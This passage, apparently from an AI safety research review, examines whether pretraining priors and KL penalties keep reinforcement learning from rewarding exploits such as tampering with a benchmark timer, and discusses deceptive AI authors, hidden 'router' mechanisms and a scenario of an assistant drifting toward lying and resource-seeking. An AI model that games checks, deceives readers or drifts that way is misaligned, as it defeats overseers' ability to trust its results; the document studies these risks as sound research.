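The slope, β, measures how strongly the behavior spreads. If α were −1 and β were 0.5, raising the rate of unsafe medical answers from 50% to 84% would raise the rate of unsafe repair advice from 16% to 31%, or to 50% if β were 1.

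For each of 14 pairs of fields, one line closely fitted the results from all five models, with an R² of at least 0.9 (1 means every point lies on the line). Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less reliable for unsafe answers (median R² of 0.67) than for flattery (0.94). Common ways of restraining training hardly changed the slope. They reduced the spread of the behavior mainly by making the model learn less of it in the first place.

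Training only part of the network changed the slope. The slope for repair advice was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical answers, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The slope was lower for the last layers in all ten pairs of fields they tested for unsafe behavior. But flattery spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

This result only partly fits the persona selection model. Unsafe habits spread in a regular way across very different subjects, as we would expect if training changes a character. But the amount of spread depended on which layers the researchers trained, even though the examples implied the same sort of author each time. So the spread depends on how training changes the network as well as on what the examples imply about a character, and the base model's prior over characters is not enough to predict it.

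### What pretraining leaves in the finished assistant

The account also predicts that the Assistant is built from characters that already existed in the base model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of chat models that separates the Assistant from other characters. According to Marks and colleagues' description of the study, the Assistant lies at one end of this direction, close to helpful, professional human types. Pushing a model's activity toward the other end seems to make it forget that it is an AI. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent humans who resemble the Assistant.

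Evidence on emotions is similar. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) detected emotional content using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes worked as well on base models as on versions trained to follow instructions. The researchers concluded that post-training rearranges representations of emotion without creating them, and that this directly supports the persona selection model. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that training changes the influence of some personas much more than others, though the effects generally keep their direction.

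Marks and colleagues warn that such findings may overstate the amount of reuse, because features learned from human text may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates from scratch. If so, current tools would mostly find the reused ones. In one study they cite, under 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model, but they don't know how much those features matter.

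Changing the pretraining text tests its influence more directly. Marks and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues (2026) increased the share of pretraining documents that describe AI systems behaving badly, or behaving well. Even after post-training, assistants behaved worse if they had seen more documents about bad behavior and better if they had seen more about good behavior. So what people write about AI affects how later AI systems act.

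*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested whether values that appear only in pretraining survive post-training. The researchers wrote an assistant character into the pretraining text, along with a constitution, a list of principles that the character cites. They then removed every example citing any of five articles of the constitution from the post-training data. The finished assistant still cited those articles 21% as often as an assistant whose post-training included them. It cited four of the five at least occasionally, and the fifth had been very rare in pretraining too.

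The experiment also found that the new character reduced misaligned behavior only when the post-training data matched it, which is less encouraging for the optimistic view. Pretraining can supply a character, but post-training has to connect the Assistant to that character rather than another. It is also easier for a model to cite a principle than to follow it when a different action earns more reward.

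None of these experiments involved a task beyond human ability. The models wrote short pieces of code, gave medical and household advice, named birds and held conversations. The results show that a character can carry behavior from one ordinary task to another. To use these results against the second premise, we have to assume that characters also carry behavior from ordinary tasks to tasks no person has done.

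### Something other than a character

Even if a character carries over, it might not control everything the system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this without choosing among them. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program, and any goals we see belong to the character because the network has none. At the other end, the network is a shoggoth, an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. It has its own, perhaps incomprehensible, goals and could drop the mask in a sufficiently unusual situation.

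The router view, which lies between these, is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for keeping users engaged. The network could learn to estimate whether a user is getting bored and, if so, switch to a different character. The system as a whole would then act to hold the user's attention, even though none of the characters had that goal.

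A router could even produce deception without a dishonest character. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that simulates Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the network to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could route questions about the Olympics to Bob, who truthfully says he doesn't know. In the second case, a search for a lying character would find nothing. Exploiting behavior on a superhuman task might arise in the same way, even though the character producing the visible output is honest.

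Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant will work out a probability with dice, and if it lands tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The same preference appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the base model typically gave both outcomes about equal odds. Pure prediction gives no reason to favor heads, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. This could mean that the network has preferences of its own, or only that the Assistant's traits also show up in the other characters it writes.

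What models write outside conversations provides less evidence for a shoggoth. When Marks and colleagues left out the usual chat formatting and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. A base model might well have done the same. If the network had strong goals of its own, we might expect to see signs of them here.

One reason for relying on characters is the view that post-training mostly draws out what the base model could already do. Marks and colleagues think this reason may weaken as developers scale up post-training. Chess and Go programs have learned to pursue goals without human examples, so reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behavior without a character to reuse. It is uncertain whether today's post-training does much of this. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled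 to learn new encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They had not noticed the persona selection model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers scaled up post-training substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression. They consider it plausible that the persona selection model will stay as useful as it has been, and also plausible that it will become much less useful.

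They suggest that characters might stop being useful when an AI works with data humans can't sense directly, such as industrial sensor readings or genomes, or directly controls equipment in hundreds of factories at once. In these settings, no human-like character could plausibly be doing the work. A task can be very difficult without meeting that condition. A proof that no mathematician could find is still a piece of mathematical writing, and we can easily imagine a brilliant and honest author for it. But nobody has ever run hundreds of factories by sending signals to every machine, and it is hard to say what an honest person doing that would be like. On this view, the second premise is more likely to hold for the factories than for the proof, even if the proof is harder.

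In a comment on the post by Marks and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, proposed a different way for the prior to stop constraining behavior. In the scenario, reinforcement learning on long tasks gradually distorts the Assistant's character without replacing it. The Assistant still thinks of itself as honest, but its idea of honesty comes to allow convenient turns of phrase. It starts to treat lying as acceptable when a task requires it. Useful steps, such as gathering resources or impressing people, slowly become goals in themselves.

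Marks asked Kokotajlo whether he meant that something descended from the Assistant would remain but would look less and less like any character in the pretraining text. Kokotajlo agreed. The scenario in *AI 2027* shows how the reuse argument could be entirely correct and still offer little protection, though it doesn't show that the Assistant will change in this way. Training would start from a point set by the prior over characters, and reward would then determine how far the model moved from there and in what direction.

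### A character with no model in the text

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a reply posted soon after the persona selection model, accepts the model as roughly true but argues that it will fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The base model's training data contains nothing written by a superintelligence, so a Claude trained to superintelligence would have to extrapolate how Claude would behave at that level.

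The post argues that when a model reasons before it acts, its character can influence both which actions it thinks of and which it rejects. Suppose a robot controlled by Claude wants to make coffee, and a baby is in the way. A kind character won't think of kicking the baby aside, and if it does, it will reject the idea because of the result. Both safeguards depend on understanding what the action would do to the baby. A superintelligence would consider actions and consequences for which people have no concepts, and the post makes up nonsense words for them to show how little our present values would guide its choices. It concludes that a great deal of reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics would fill the gap, a process quite unlike the way humans develop their values.

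This argument is strongest for a system that has to decide what is good for humanity in unfamiliar terms, and weaker for the superhuman tasks that models do today. For example, a model that speeds up training code needs no new moral concept to recognize that it is tampering with the clock that times the code.

Commenters on the post raised two further objections. One pointed out that humans who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either, so the lack of an example isn't a problem specific to language models. The other argued that a model keeps acting on the motives that training has been strengthening, so it doesn't have to guess what a superintelligence would be like. On this view, the danger is a character that only pretended to be good and stops pretending once it has enough power. The second objection assumes that those motives stay stable as ability grows,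 and Kokotajlo doubts that they do.

People could also add the missing character to the training text. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories and descriptions of admirable AI systems, especially to teach traits that human characters rarely have, such as being comfortable with being switched off or working with many copies of oneself. A description of an AI that does superhuman work honestly, and reports when it can't, would be an obvious addition. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier chatbots already appears to influence the characters of current assistants, although nobody planned this.

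But a model can play a part without having a stable character behind it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, reserves the word "persona" for stable regions in the space of a model's possible traits, to which its behavior tends to return, and suggests that many of the characters a model can play may not occupy such a region. Reinforcement learning on superhuman tasks would test whether a character written for the purpose occupies one.

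## What a text predictor expects when asked for superhuman work

A base model may have expectations about who does superhuman work even if its training text contains no superhuman characters. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it would expect such work to come from an AI, possibly one trying to deceive its readers. If so, the prior does influence behavior on superhuman tasks, contrary to the second premise, but that influence may be harmful.

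On this view, a language model predicts the world that produces text, so whatever we put in the prompt is evidence about who is writing, when and why.

### From quality to author

Suppose we show a predictor an exceptionally strong game of chess. If the game was played in 1990, the players were most likely two exceptional people. By 2022, chess programs had become both common and better than people, so a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a program.

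Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect:

odds of an AI author = (AI share of authors / human share) × (AI success rate / human success rate)

In an invented example, 1% of authors are AIs, and humans reach a certain quality once in a million attempts while AIs reach it once in a hundred. The odds that a text of that quality came from an AI are then (1/99) × 10,000, or about 100 to 1. The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

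| Change | AI share | Human success | AI success | Likeliest author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | AI, about 100 to 1 |
| AI authors are rarer | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | About even |
| AI authors are as common as humans | 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | AI, 10,000 to 1 |
| Humans succeed more often | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Human, about 10 to 1 |
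| AIs succeed less often | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Human, about 10 to 1 |
| Humans almost never succeed | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100 | AI, about 100,000 to 1 |

If humans and AIs succeed equally often, quality is no evidence of who wrote the text, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 in favor of a human author. Hubinger and colleagues expect AIs to write more of the internet and to get better at it, and both changes would raise the odds of an AI author.

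How strongly the quality of a work suggests an AI made it depends on the field. The evidence is extremely strong in chess but still modest in literary prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human* (2025) reports that in comparisons for 30 well-known authors, readers preferred the quality of the AI's writing for 28. The preference rates ranged from 49% to 92%. If one of two passages is by an AI and a reader prefers the first, the odds that the AI wrote the first are therefore between about even and 11 to 1.

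Hubinger and colleagues also found an early sign that a model can infer from a text that its author is an AI. A version of GPT-3.5 wrote a short article about the future of AI and ended it by crediting "an AI writer". When the credit came at the start, before any of the article, the model filled in the name Sophia. However, OpenAI had trained this version to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. The article was also quite ordinary, so the clues were more likely its subject and style than its quality.

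### From an AI to a dangerous AI

The high quality of a text can show that its author is probably an AI without showing whether that AI is honest. If 10% of AIs are dishonest and both kinds succeed equally often, the probability that a successful AI is dishonest is still 10%. But if the dishonest ones succeed once in a hundred attempts and the honest ones once in a thousand, a success raises that probability to just over half.

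How strongly a superhuman result suggests cheating depends on what the predictor sees. A bare report of a 52x speedup is evidence that the timing was rigged, because rigging it is much easier than achieving the speedup, but a computer-checked proof is hardly evidence of cheating.

In Hubinger and colleagues' main example, we ask a predictor for a full solution to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, published one year from now. People are very unlikely to solve the problem that quickly. A deceptive AI is also unlikely to publish a false solution to manipulate its readers, but the predictor might assign this a higher probability. In that case, it would output the text it predicts the deceptive AI would write.

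The predictor can try to predict what such an AI would write even if its training text contains nothing by one. It only has to model such an AI as possible, as people already do. The predictor also does not have to be superhuman itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would. We would be foolish to take that researcher's advice, even though they have only human abilities.

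The argument implies a limit on how surprising a request can safely be. A powerful enough deceptive AI could fake almost any evidence, so if one exists, no observation is very surprising. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to such an AI already existing. If we show it an achievement that people had a one in 100 chance of producing, people are the more likely source by about 100 to 1. If people's chance was one in a million, the deceptive AI is the more likely source by about 100 to 1.

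This calculation assumes that the AI knows what we will ask for and has a reason to fake it. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the danger shrinks if either assumption might be false. In the last example, if only one such AI in a thousand would fake the achievement, people would again be the more likely source, by 10 to 1. A deceptive AI has an obvious reason to fake a solution to alignment, since people might use it to build their next AI, but much less reason to fake a faster training program. The argument is therefore more worrying for sweeping requests about the future of AI than for most superhuman tasks that models do today.

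### When the predictor aims too low

A prompt that asks for excellent work doesn't show that such work will follow. Most documents that promise a breakthrough don't contain one, and a good text predictor will have learned this.

Hubinger and colleagues prompted a version of GPT-3.5 with the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model generated text that said there is unfortunately no single solution and recommended defining the system's goals and developing a framework. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organization, the model generated text announcing a full solution, but the passage they print only describes the report and contains no solution.

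The same kind of arithmetic explains the first response. If a million documents claim to solve a problem for every one that does, an accurate predictor will follow a heading that claims a solution with a real one about one time in a million, even if the network could find the solution. If nobody alive could plausibly do a task, a model predicting present-day text will predict that the task remains undone, and it won't use its own ability to do it.

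A prompt could ask for a document from the future, when people may know more, but a model trained only on past text may treat a future date as a sign of fiction. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. The researchers suggest that training on text in the order it was written, or labeling every document with its true date and source, could teach a model to make real predictions about the future.

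A predictor that underperforms is disappointing, but it isn't exploiting anything. To get better work, we have to give it stronger evidence that the work is excellent. That evidence also makes an AI author more likely, which brings back the first problem.

### Asking only for what people could do

As a remedy, Hubinger and colleagues propose asking only for work that people could do without help from AI. They set the limit well above an average person's ability, including any task that a group of highly capable people could finish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years.

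One proposal is to write a series of increasingly demanding prompts, measure how well the model performs on each, and stop when performance stops improving. Beyond that point, a more demanding prompt makes the model more likely to predict what an AI would write, without improving the work.

The prompt can also describe a world with fewer AIs. It could say that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or even that alignment researchers are continuing their work after a nuclear war. But each of these events is also unlikely, and a prompt can only be so improbable before it stops being safe. Developers could instead train only on text from before powerful AIs existed, but they would give up a lot of useful data.

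Long projects are especially difficult. If we ask for a year of research, then give the model the result and ask for another year, the second prompt contains a year of research that appeared overnight, which is much harder to attribute to people than research that took a year. Running many short projects in parallel avoids this problem but creates more chances for a bad result. If each run has an independent probability *p* of imitating a deceptive AI, we should expect one such run in every 1/*p* on average.

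Hubinger and colleagues say they know of no way to align a predictor that is more capable than any group of people working without AI. They hope that models below that limit will be useful enough to help researchers work out what to do about models above it.

Many of today's records may surpass what anyone has done but not what people could do. For example, a good team might have found the disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture in five years of work.

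But staying below the limit is not always enough. People could have written most of the code that AIs now write, but AIs write so much code that an AI may still be the most likely author of a new piece. The remedy works best when AIs do little of the work, which was much more true in early 2023 than it is in 2026.

### When the model has learned that it is an AI

The argument so far has been about a pure text predictor, but companies now train their models to answer as AI assistants. Hubinger and colleagues thought this was probably a bad idea because it leads a predictor to imitate AIs.

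If this training has already led the model to take the author to be an AI, good work can't raise that probability much. The model is still uncertain about what kind of AI the author is. A user's request for a difficult proof provides little evidence about that, but post-training provides a lot, and so do the descriptions of AIs in the pretraining text if the persona selection model is right. For such a model, a difficult request is less of a danger than any sign that the AI doing the work is dishonest.

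Hubinger and colleagues call it "plausible, but uncertain" that a model trained on rewards is still a predictor. In support, they cite a result by Korbak and colleagues that training with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian update. In the formula from the bug-fixing example, the base model's probabilities are the prior, and the factor exp(reward / β) is the evidence. On this reading, rewarding a model for superhuman results is like telling a predictor that the author of the text gets such results. But an AI that is helpful and one that only pretends to be helpful could both fit that description, and we may not be able to tell from the reward which one the model has learned to imitate.

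Training with rewards might also turn the model into something other than a predictor. It could give the machinery that simulates how people pursue goals direct control of the model's outputs and discard the rest of the predictor. Choosing a safer author to predict would then no longer help, because the model would not be predicting an author.

Two studies from November 2026 test whether models can infer who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked heavily post-trained models to identify a text's author without tools or a list of candidates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human-written English texts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Post-training hasn't removed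 these models' ability to infer an author.

The models explained their verdicts by style and content, and superhuman quality was not among the main clues. They took hedged claims and explicitly stated morals as signs of an AI, and precise technical detail as a sign of a human. Dates hardly affected the strongest models' verdicts, although the chess example depends on dates. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, three of the strongest models changed at most four verdicts about who wrote the prose and at most four about who had the ideas. We would expect this if the wording was already strong enough evidence to outweigh the date.

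Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, directly tested the effect of the prior odds on six much smaller models, before and after post-training. He told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study were by AIs, then asked them about the authorship of German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Going from 20% to 80% changes the odds of an AI author from 1:4 to 4:1, so by Bayes' rule a model should multiply its odds for every text by 16. The models responded to the stated share, as the argument requires, but the base models changed their odds by less than a factor of 16 and most of the post-trained models by more.

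Laubrock also found that simple classifiers could usually distinguish human from AI texts using the models' internal activity, even when the models' own answers were at or below chance. On average, post-training made the answers worse. A model's answers about an author may therefore be a poor guide to what it represents internally about that author, at least in small models.

Both studies asked models to name or classify an author. Hubinger and colleagues' argument also requires that the inferred author change how the model does the work. The experiment with biographical facts about Hitler shows that this can happen, but those facts pointed to a particular person and had nothing to do with the quality of the work. A closer test would give a model several versions of a half-optimized training program, varying how good the existing work is and whether it seems to come from a person, an honest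 AI or a dishonest one, and count how often the model tampers with the timer.

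## How much a prior can hold back an optimizer

The objection's third premise is that optimization pressure alone decides which behavior training reinforces wherever the prior doesn't favor intended behavior. We can partly check this by calculating how much extra reward for exploiting would cancel the initial advantage that a good prior gives honest work. The answer depends on how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point.

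### How much reward cancels a head start

When developers train with a KL penalty, the algorithm tries to maximize this quantity:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that this quantity is highest when the model follows the formula from the bug-fixing example: base probability × exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

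If we divide this formula for an exploit by the same formula for the intended solution, the rescaling cancels and leaves the odds of exploiting:

new odds = base odds × exp(reward gap / β)

The reward gap is the exploit's reward minus the intended solution's. Suppose the base odds of exploiting are 1 to 10,000. The exploit becomes as likely as the intended solution when exp(gap / β) reaches 10,000, at a gap of β × ln(10,000), or about 9.2β. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.2, even the largest possible gap leaves the odds of exploiting at about 1 to 67. If β is 0.05, the same gap raises the odds to almost 50,000 to 1 in favor of exploiting.

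A stronger prior helps less than we might expect, because the required reward gap grows only with the logarithm of the odds. Making the exploit ten times rarer in the base model adds 2.3β to the gap. At base odds of one to a billion, the required gap is 20.7β, only slightly more than twice the gap at one to 10,000. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula for human approval and for automatic checks, so the source of the reward doesn't change these results.

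The formula describes where training would end, given enough time and a flexible enough network. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies training with unreliable checks, describes how the penalty acts along the way. Like a spring, the penalty pulls the logarithm of the odds of bad answers back toward its starting value, with a force of β times the distance it has moved. If reward pushes the other way with a constant force equal to the reward gap, the two forces balance at a distance of gap / β, which matches the odds formula. With a β of 0.001 and a gap of 1, the penalty's force is still less than a hundredth of the reward's when the odds of bad answers have risen from 1:10,000 to 1:1.

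Without any penalty, the ideal end point puts all the probability on the output with the highest reward, or on several outputs if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward were perfect. With a very small penalty, the formula still uses the prior, but only to divide the probability among outputs that tie for the highest reward. In the bug-fixing example, where the honest fix and the trick earned the same reward, that would favor the honest fix.

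*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that even this holds in real training. A network usually can't represent the ideal probabilities exactly, but it can easily learn to repeat one answer that passes. Suppose one version of a model keeps most of the base model's variety, is 3 nats from it and passes the check 95% of the time. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence and corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) Another version always gives the same passing answer and is 50 nats from the base model. The second version scores higher if its extra 0.05 of average reward exceeds the penalty for its extra 47 nats, which happens when β is below about 0.001. The answer it repeats could be honest or a trick, and the base model's odds no longer guarantee which.

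### Picking the best of many attempts

Developers can also apply optimization pressure without changing the model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a reward model or an automatic check picks the one with the highest score. Researchers commonly used this formula for how far the chosen answers diverge from the model's usual ones:

KL divergence = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model, ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, gives about 3.6 nats for n = 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is only an upper limit. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, and one is better than the other. However many samples we take, the divergence never exceeds ln(2), or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without bound. The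 formula is nearly right when every answer is so unlikely that samples rarely repeat, which is typical of long texts.

Best-of-n also has a limit that the penalty formula lacks. It can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, because it only selects from n answers the model wrote. If an exploit has a base probability of one in 10,000 and outscores everything else, best-of-n selects it about 1% of the time at n = 100. At n = 10,000, it selects the exploit 63% of the time, although the divergence is still at most 8.2 nats.

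These figures also show that a model can use an exploit while staying close to the base model in KL divergence. If the base model uses an exploit with probability one in 10,000, a model that always uses it must diverge by at least 9.2 nats, but one that uses it one time in ten can diverge by as little as about 0.6 nats. A low divergence therefore means that a model rarely departs from the base model's habits or departs only toward fairly likely behavior, but those departures may still be harmful.

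In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the harm from too much optimization. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, the three researchers defined one reward as the real one and built a simpler proxy that agreed with it closely on the base model's usual outputs. They then optimized for the proxy and used KL divergence to measure the amount of optimization. The real reward rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola. For example, if the real reward were 4d − d², where d is the amount of optimization, it would peak at d = 2 and return to zero at d = 4, and this decline would not be visible in the proxy reward.

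A KL penalty may hold an optimizer back little more than stopping training early would. Hubinger and colleagues report that, at the same KL divergence, models trained with an explicit penalty earned more proxy reward but no more real reward than models trained without one. They add that this result concerns only how much reward a model gets. Two models with the same real reward can still generalize differently, and the higher proxy reward implies that the penalized models had learned different behavior.

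### Whether developers still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the most advanced language models were trained with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive model. The published methods for training reasoning models no longer fit that description well.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers use the penalty with automatic checks as well as with human approval. The penalty is part of GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. But DAPO, a prominent 2025 refinement of GRPO, removes the penalty, according to *ARMOR* (2026) and *BFS-PO* (2026).

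*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's main models, says that the best strength for the penalty varies by field, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can give better results. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics, reports removing the penalty because it requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory, and both copies wouldn't fit on the two processors used.

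*Euston* (2026), which trains a model to judge mathematical claims true or false, keeps a penalty with a weight of 0.001. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the odds formula, training would multiply the odds of a rewarded answer over an unrewarded one by e¹⁰⁰⁰, a 435-digit number large enough to overcome any head start from human text. In practice, GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and developers stop long before the model reaches the optimum the formula describes, so the formula exaggerates how far the model moves. But it still suggests that stopping early and the difficulty of finding an exploit do more than the penalty to keep such a model near its prior.

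Removing the penalty can also hurt performance. In *APO* (2025), a model for reasoning about images learned faster without the penalty but later began to lose reasoning ability, and it did worse on general tests than a model trained with the penalty. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found little difference. Under ordinary GRPO, average accuracy on mathematics and reasoning problems was 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. The reasons these papers give for keeping or dropping the penalty are about accuracy, memory use and forgetting, so developers may well weaken it without considering how it affects intended behavior.

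Even with a penalty, the model may not stay near human text. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a penalty when reward came only at the end of a task. However, the penalty in that experiment kept the models close to their own recent outputs, and the models had no pretraining. Developers often start with a language model that has already been trained on example conversations. *Euston*, for example, began with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had post-trained. A penalty for moving away from such a model preserves whatever habits its earlier training left, including any bad ones.

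The direction in which the penalty measures divergence also matters. It penalizes the model for writing things the starting model would rarely write, but only slightly for no longer writing things the starting model often wrote. If the starting model uses an honest method half the time and training eliminates that method, leaving everything else in proportion, the divergence is only 0.7 nats. *ARMOR* observed a similar asymmetry, in which a larger β greatly reduced the first kind of change but was much less effective against the second.

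Most of these algorithms still have a different safeguard, which is a limit on how much the model can change in one update. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum post, suggests that such limits make language models less likely than older game-playing programs to find bizarre solutions, because training has to build on strategies that have already worked. This is plausible for a single update, but many small updates can add up to a large change. *BFS-PO* uses settings that remove the training incentive to raise the probability of a piece of text by more than 28% in one update. A piece whose probability rose by 28% in every update would be over 10,000 times as likely after 38 updates.

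A reply to the post argues that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, keeping the text fluent but hardly constraining long-term plans, so a model can still write natural-sounding paragraphs that lead it to conclude it should cheat. *Right in the Right Way* found something similar on the Countdown task, where penalties on small pieces of text didn't prevent dishonest programs.

### Which successes training can reinforce

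Even with little or no penalty, the prior affects what the model tries, and training can only reinforce what the model has tried. To illustrate the size of this effect with invented figures, an imagined model works honestly in 99.9% of its attempts at a task and tries to exploit the check in the other 0.1%. One in ten attempted exploits succeeds. The table shows the results of a million attempts at four tasks that differ only in how often honest work succeeds.

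| Honest success rate | Honest successes | Successful exploits | Share of successes | Odds of exploiting after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 299,700 | 100 | Honest, about 3,000 to 1 | Fall to a third |
| 5% | 49,950 | 100 | Honest, about 500 to 1 | Double |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 100 | 100 | About even | Rise 1,000-fold |
| 1 in a million | About 1 | 100 | Exploits, about 100 to 1 | Rise 100,000-fold |

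The last column assumes that one round of training makes the model copy its own successful attempts in proportion to how often they occurred. Real algorithms take smaller steps in the same direction.

The same prior over characters can lead to opposite results, as with the engineer and the gamer. Training makes the model even more honest on the first task, while almost everything it reinforces on the last task is an exploit.

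In the second row, 500 out of 501 successes are initially honest, but an exploit succeeds twice as often per attempt as honest work does, so each round doubles the odds of exploiting. If the success rates stayed the same, the model would exploit in about half of its attempts after ten rounds and in all but one in a thousand after twenty. In this example, the success rates determine whether exploiting becomes as common as honest work, and the prior affects how long that takes.

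But success rates change during training. If the success rate of honest work rose from 5% to above 10% within the first few rounds, the odds of exploiting would start to fall again. A strong prior can therefore matter a great deal, because it gives the model time to get better at honest work. This is a reason to reject the word "alone" in the third premise, at least for tasks on which honest work succeeds often enough to improve.

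In the example, trouble starts when honest work succeeds less often per attempt than exploiting does, whether or not the task exceeds human ability. This can happen on an easy task if the check is poor, and it might not happen on a superhuman task if the check is very good. If a proof checker reduces the success rate of exploits to one in a billion, honest work that succeeds once in a million attempts still succeeds a thousand times as often.

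On the hardest tasks, all attempts will most likely fail at first. In the last row, only about one attempt in 10,000 earns any reward. If an algorithm samples 16 attempts at a time, 99.8% of the groups contain no success, so the group average gives it nothing to learn from. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all wrong or all right and samples replacements. This makes training more efficient, but the few groups it keeps from such a task would be those with a rewarded attempt, and in 99 out of 100 of them that attempt would be an exploit.

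Partial credit can lead training to favor honest work even when the model can't honestly achieve the full speedup. Suppose a full speedup earns a reward of 1, a genuine but modest speedup earns 0.3, and half of honest attempts achieve the modest one. An honest attempt then earns 0.15 on average, while an attempted exploit that gets the full reward 10% of the time earns 0.1, so training initially favors honest work. But if the model gets better at exploiting and succeeds more than 15% of the time, training favors exploits instead.

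The odds formula shows the same weakness at the end of training. The successful exploit still earns 0.7 more than the modest speedup, and the base model produces about 5,000 modest speedups for every successful exploit. At a β of 0.1, the modest speedup remains more likely by about 4.6 to 1, but at 0.05 the exploit is more likely by about 240 to 1. Partial credit therefore works best if honest work can eventually earn the full reward. It also has to be hard to fake, because otherwise the model can exploit it too.

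Raising the difficulty gradually also helps. Suppose the model from the example first trains for five rounds on tasks where honest work succeeds 30% of the time. The odds of exploiting fall from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 243,000. If developers then switch directly to the task where honest work succeeds once in a million, the first round raises the odds of exploiting 100,000-fold, to about 1 to 2.4. Honest attempts are still in the majority, but after the second round exploits lead by about 41,000 to 1, so the easy training has kept exploits in the minority for only one extra round.

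A smoother sequence works much better. If each level is only slightly harder than the last, what the model learns on one level may let it succeed honestly 30% of the time on the next. The odds that it exploits the check then keep falling with each level, even past human level. For this to work, the check must be equally hard to fool at every level, and the habit of working honestly must carry over from easier tasks to harder ones. Some tasks also have no useful halfway points, such as proving a conjecture, which either has a proof or doesn't.

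### What a careful imitator can't rule out

Penalizing an AI during training for straying from a model of human behavior discourages actions that are unlikely under that model. Cohen and colleagues argue that even a strong penalty fails when the model is only a good guess about what people would do.

A KL penalty that keeps a model close to an imitator of a person doesn't necessarily keep it close to the person. Suppose a person would never tamper with a timer, but a model trained to imitate her gives tampering a probability of 1%. A second model that also tampers 1% of the time has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what she never would.

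Better training may not drive that 1% toward zero. To show why, Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction. This imitator considers every program that could be generating a person's actions. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2 to the power −L, so shorter programs count for more. After each action, the imitator shifts weight toward the programs that predicted it well, then predicts the next action by averaging all the programs' predictions according to their weights.

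Their main theorem is about what happens after an event that has never occurred before. For any level of reward below the best possible, there is a policy, or way of acting, that exceeds that level after the event, with a KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, of less than:

K(reward) + K(event) + K(target) + d

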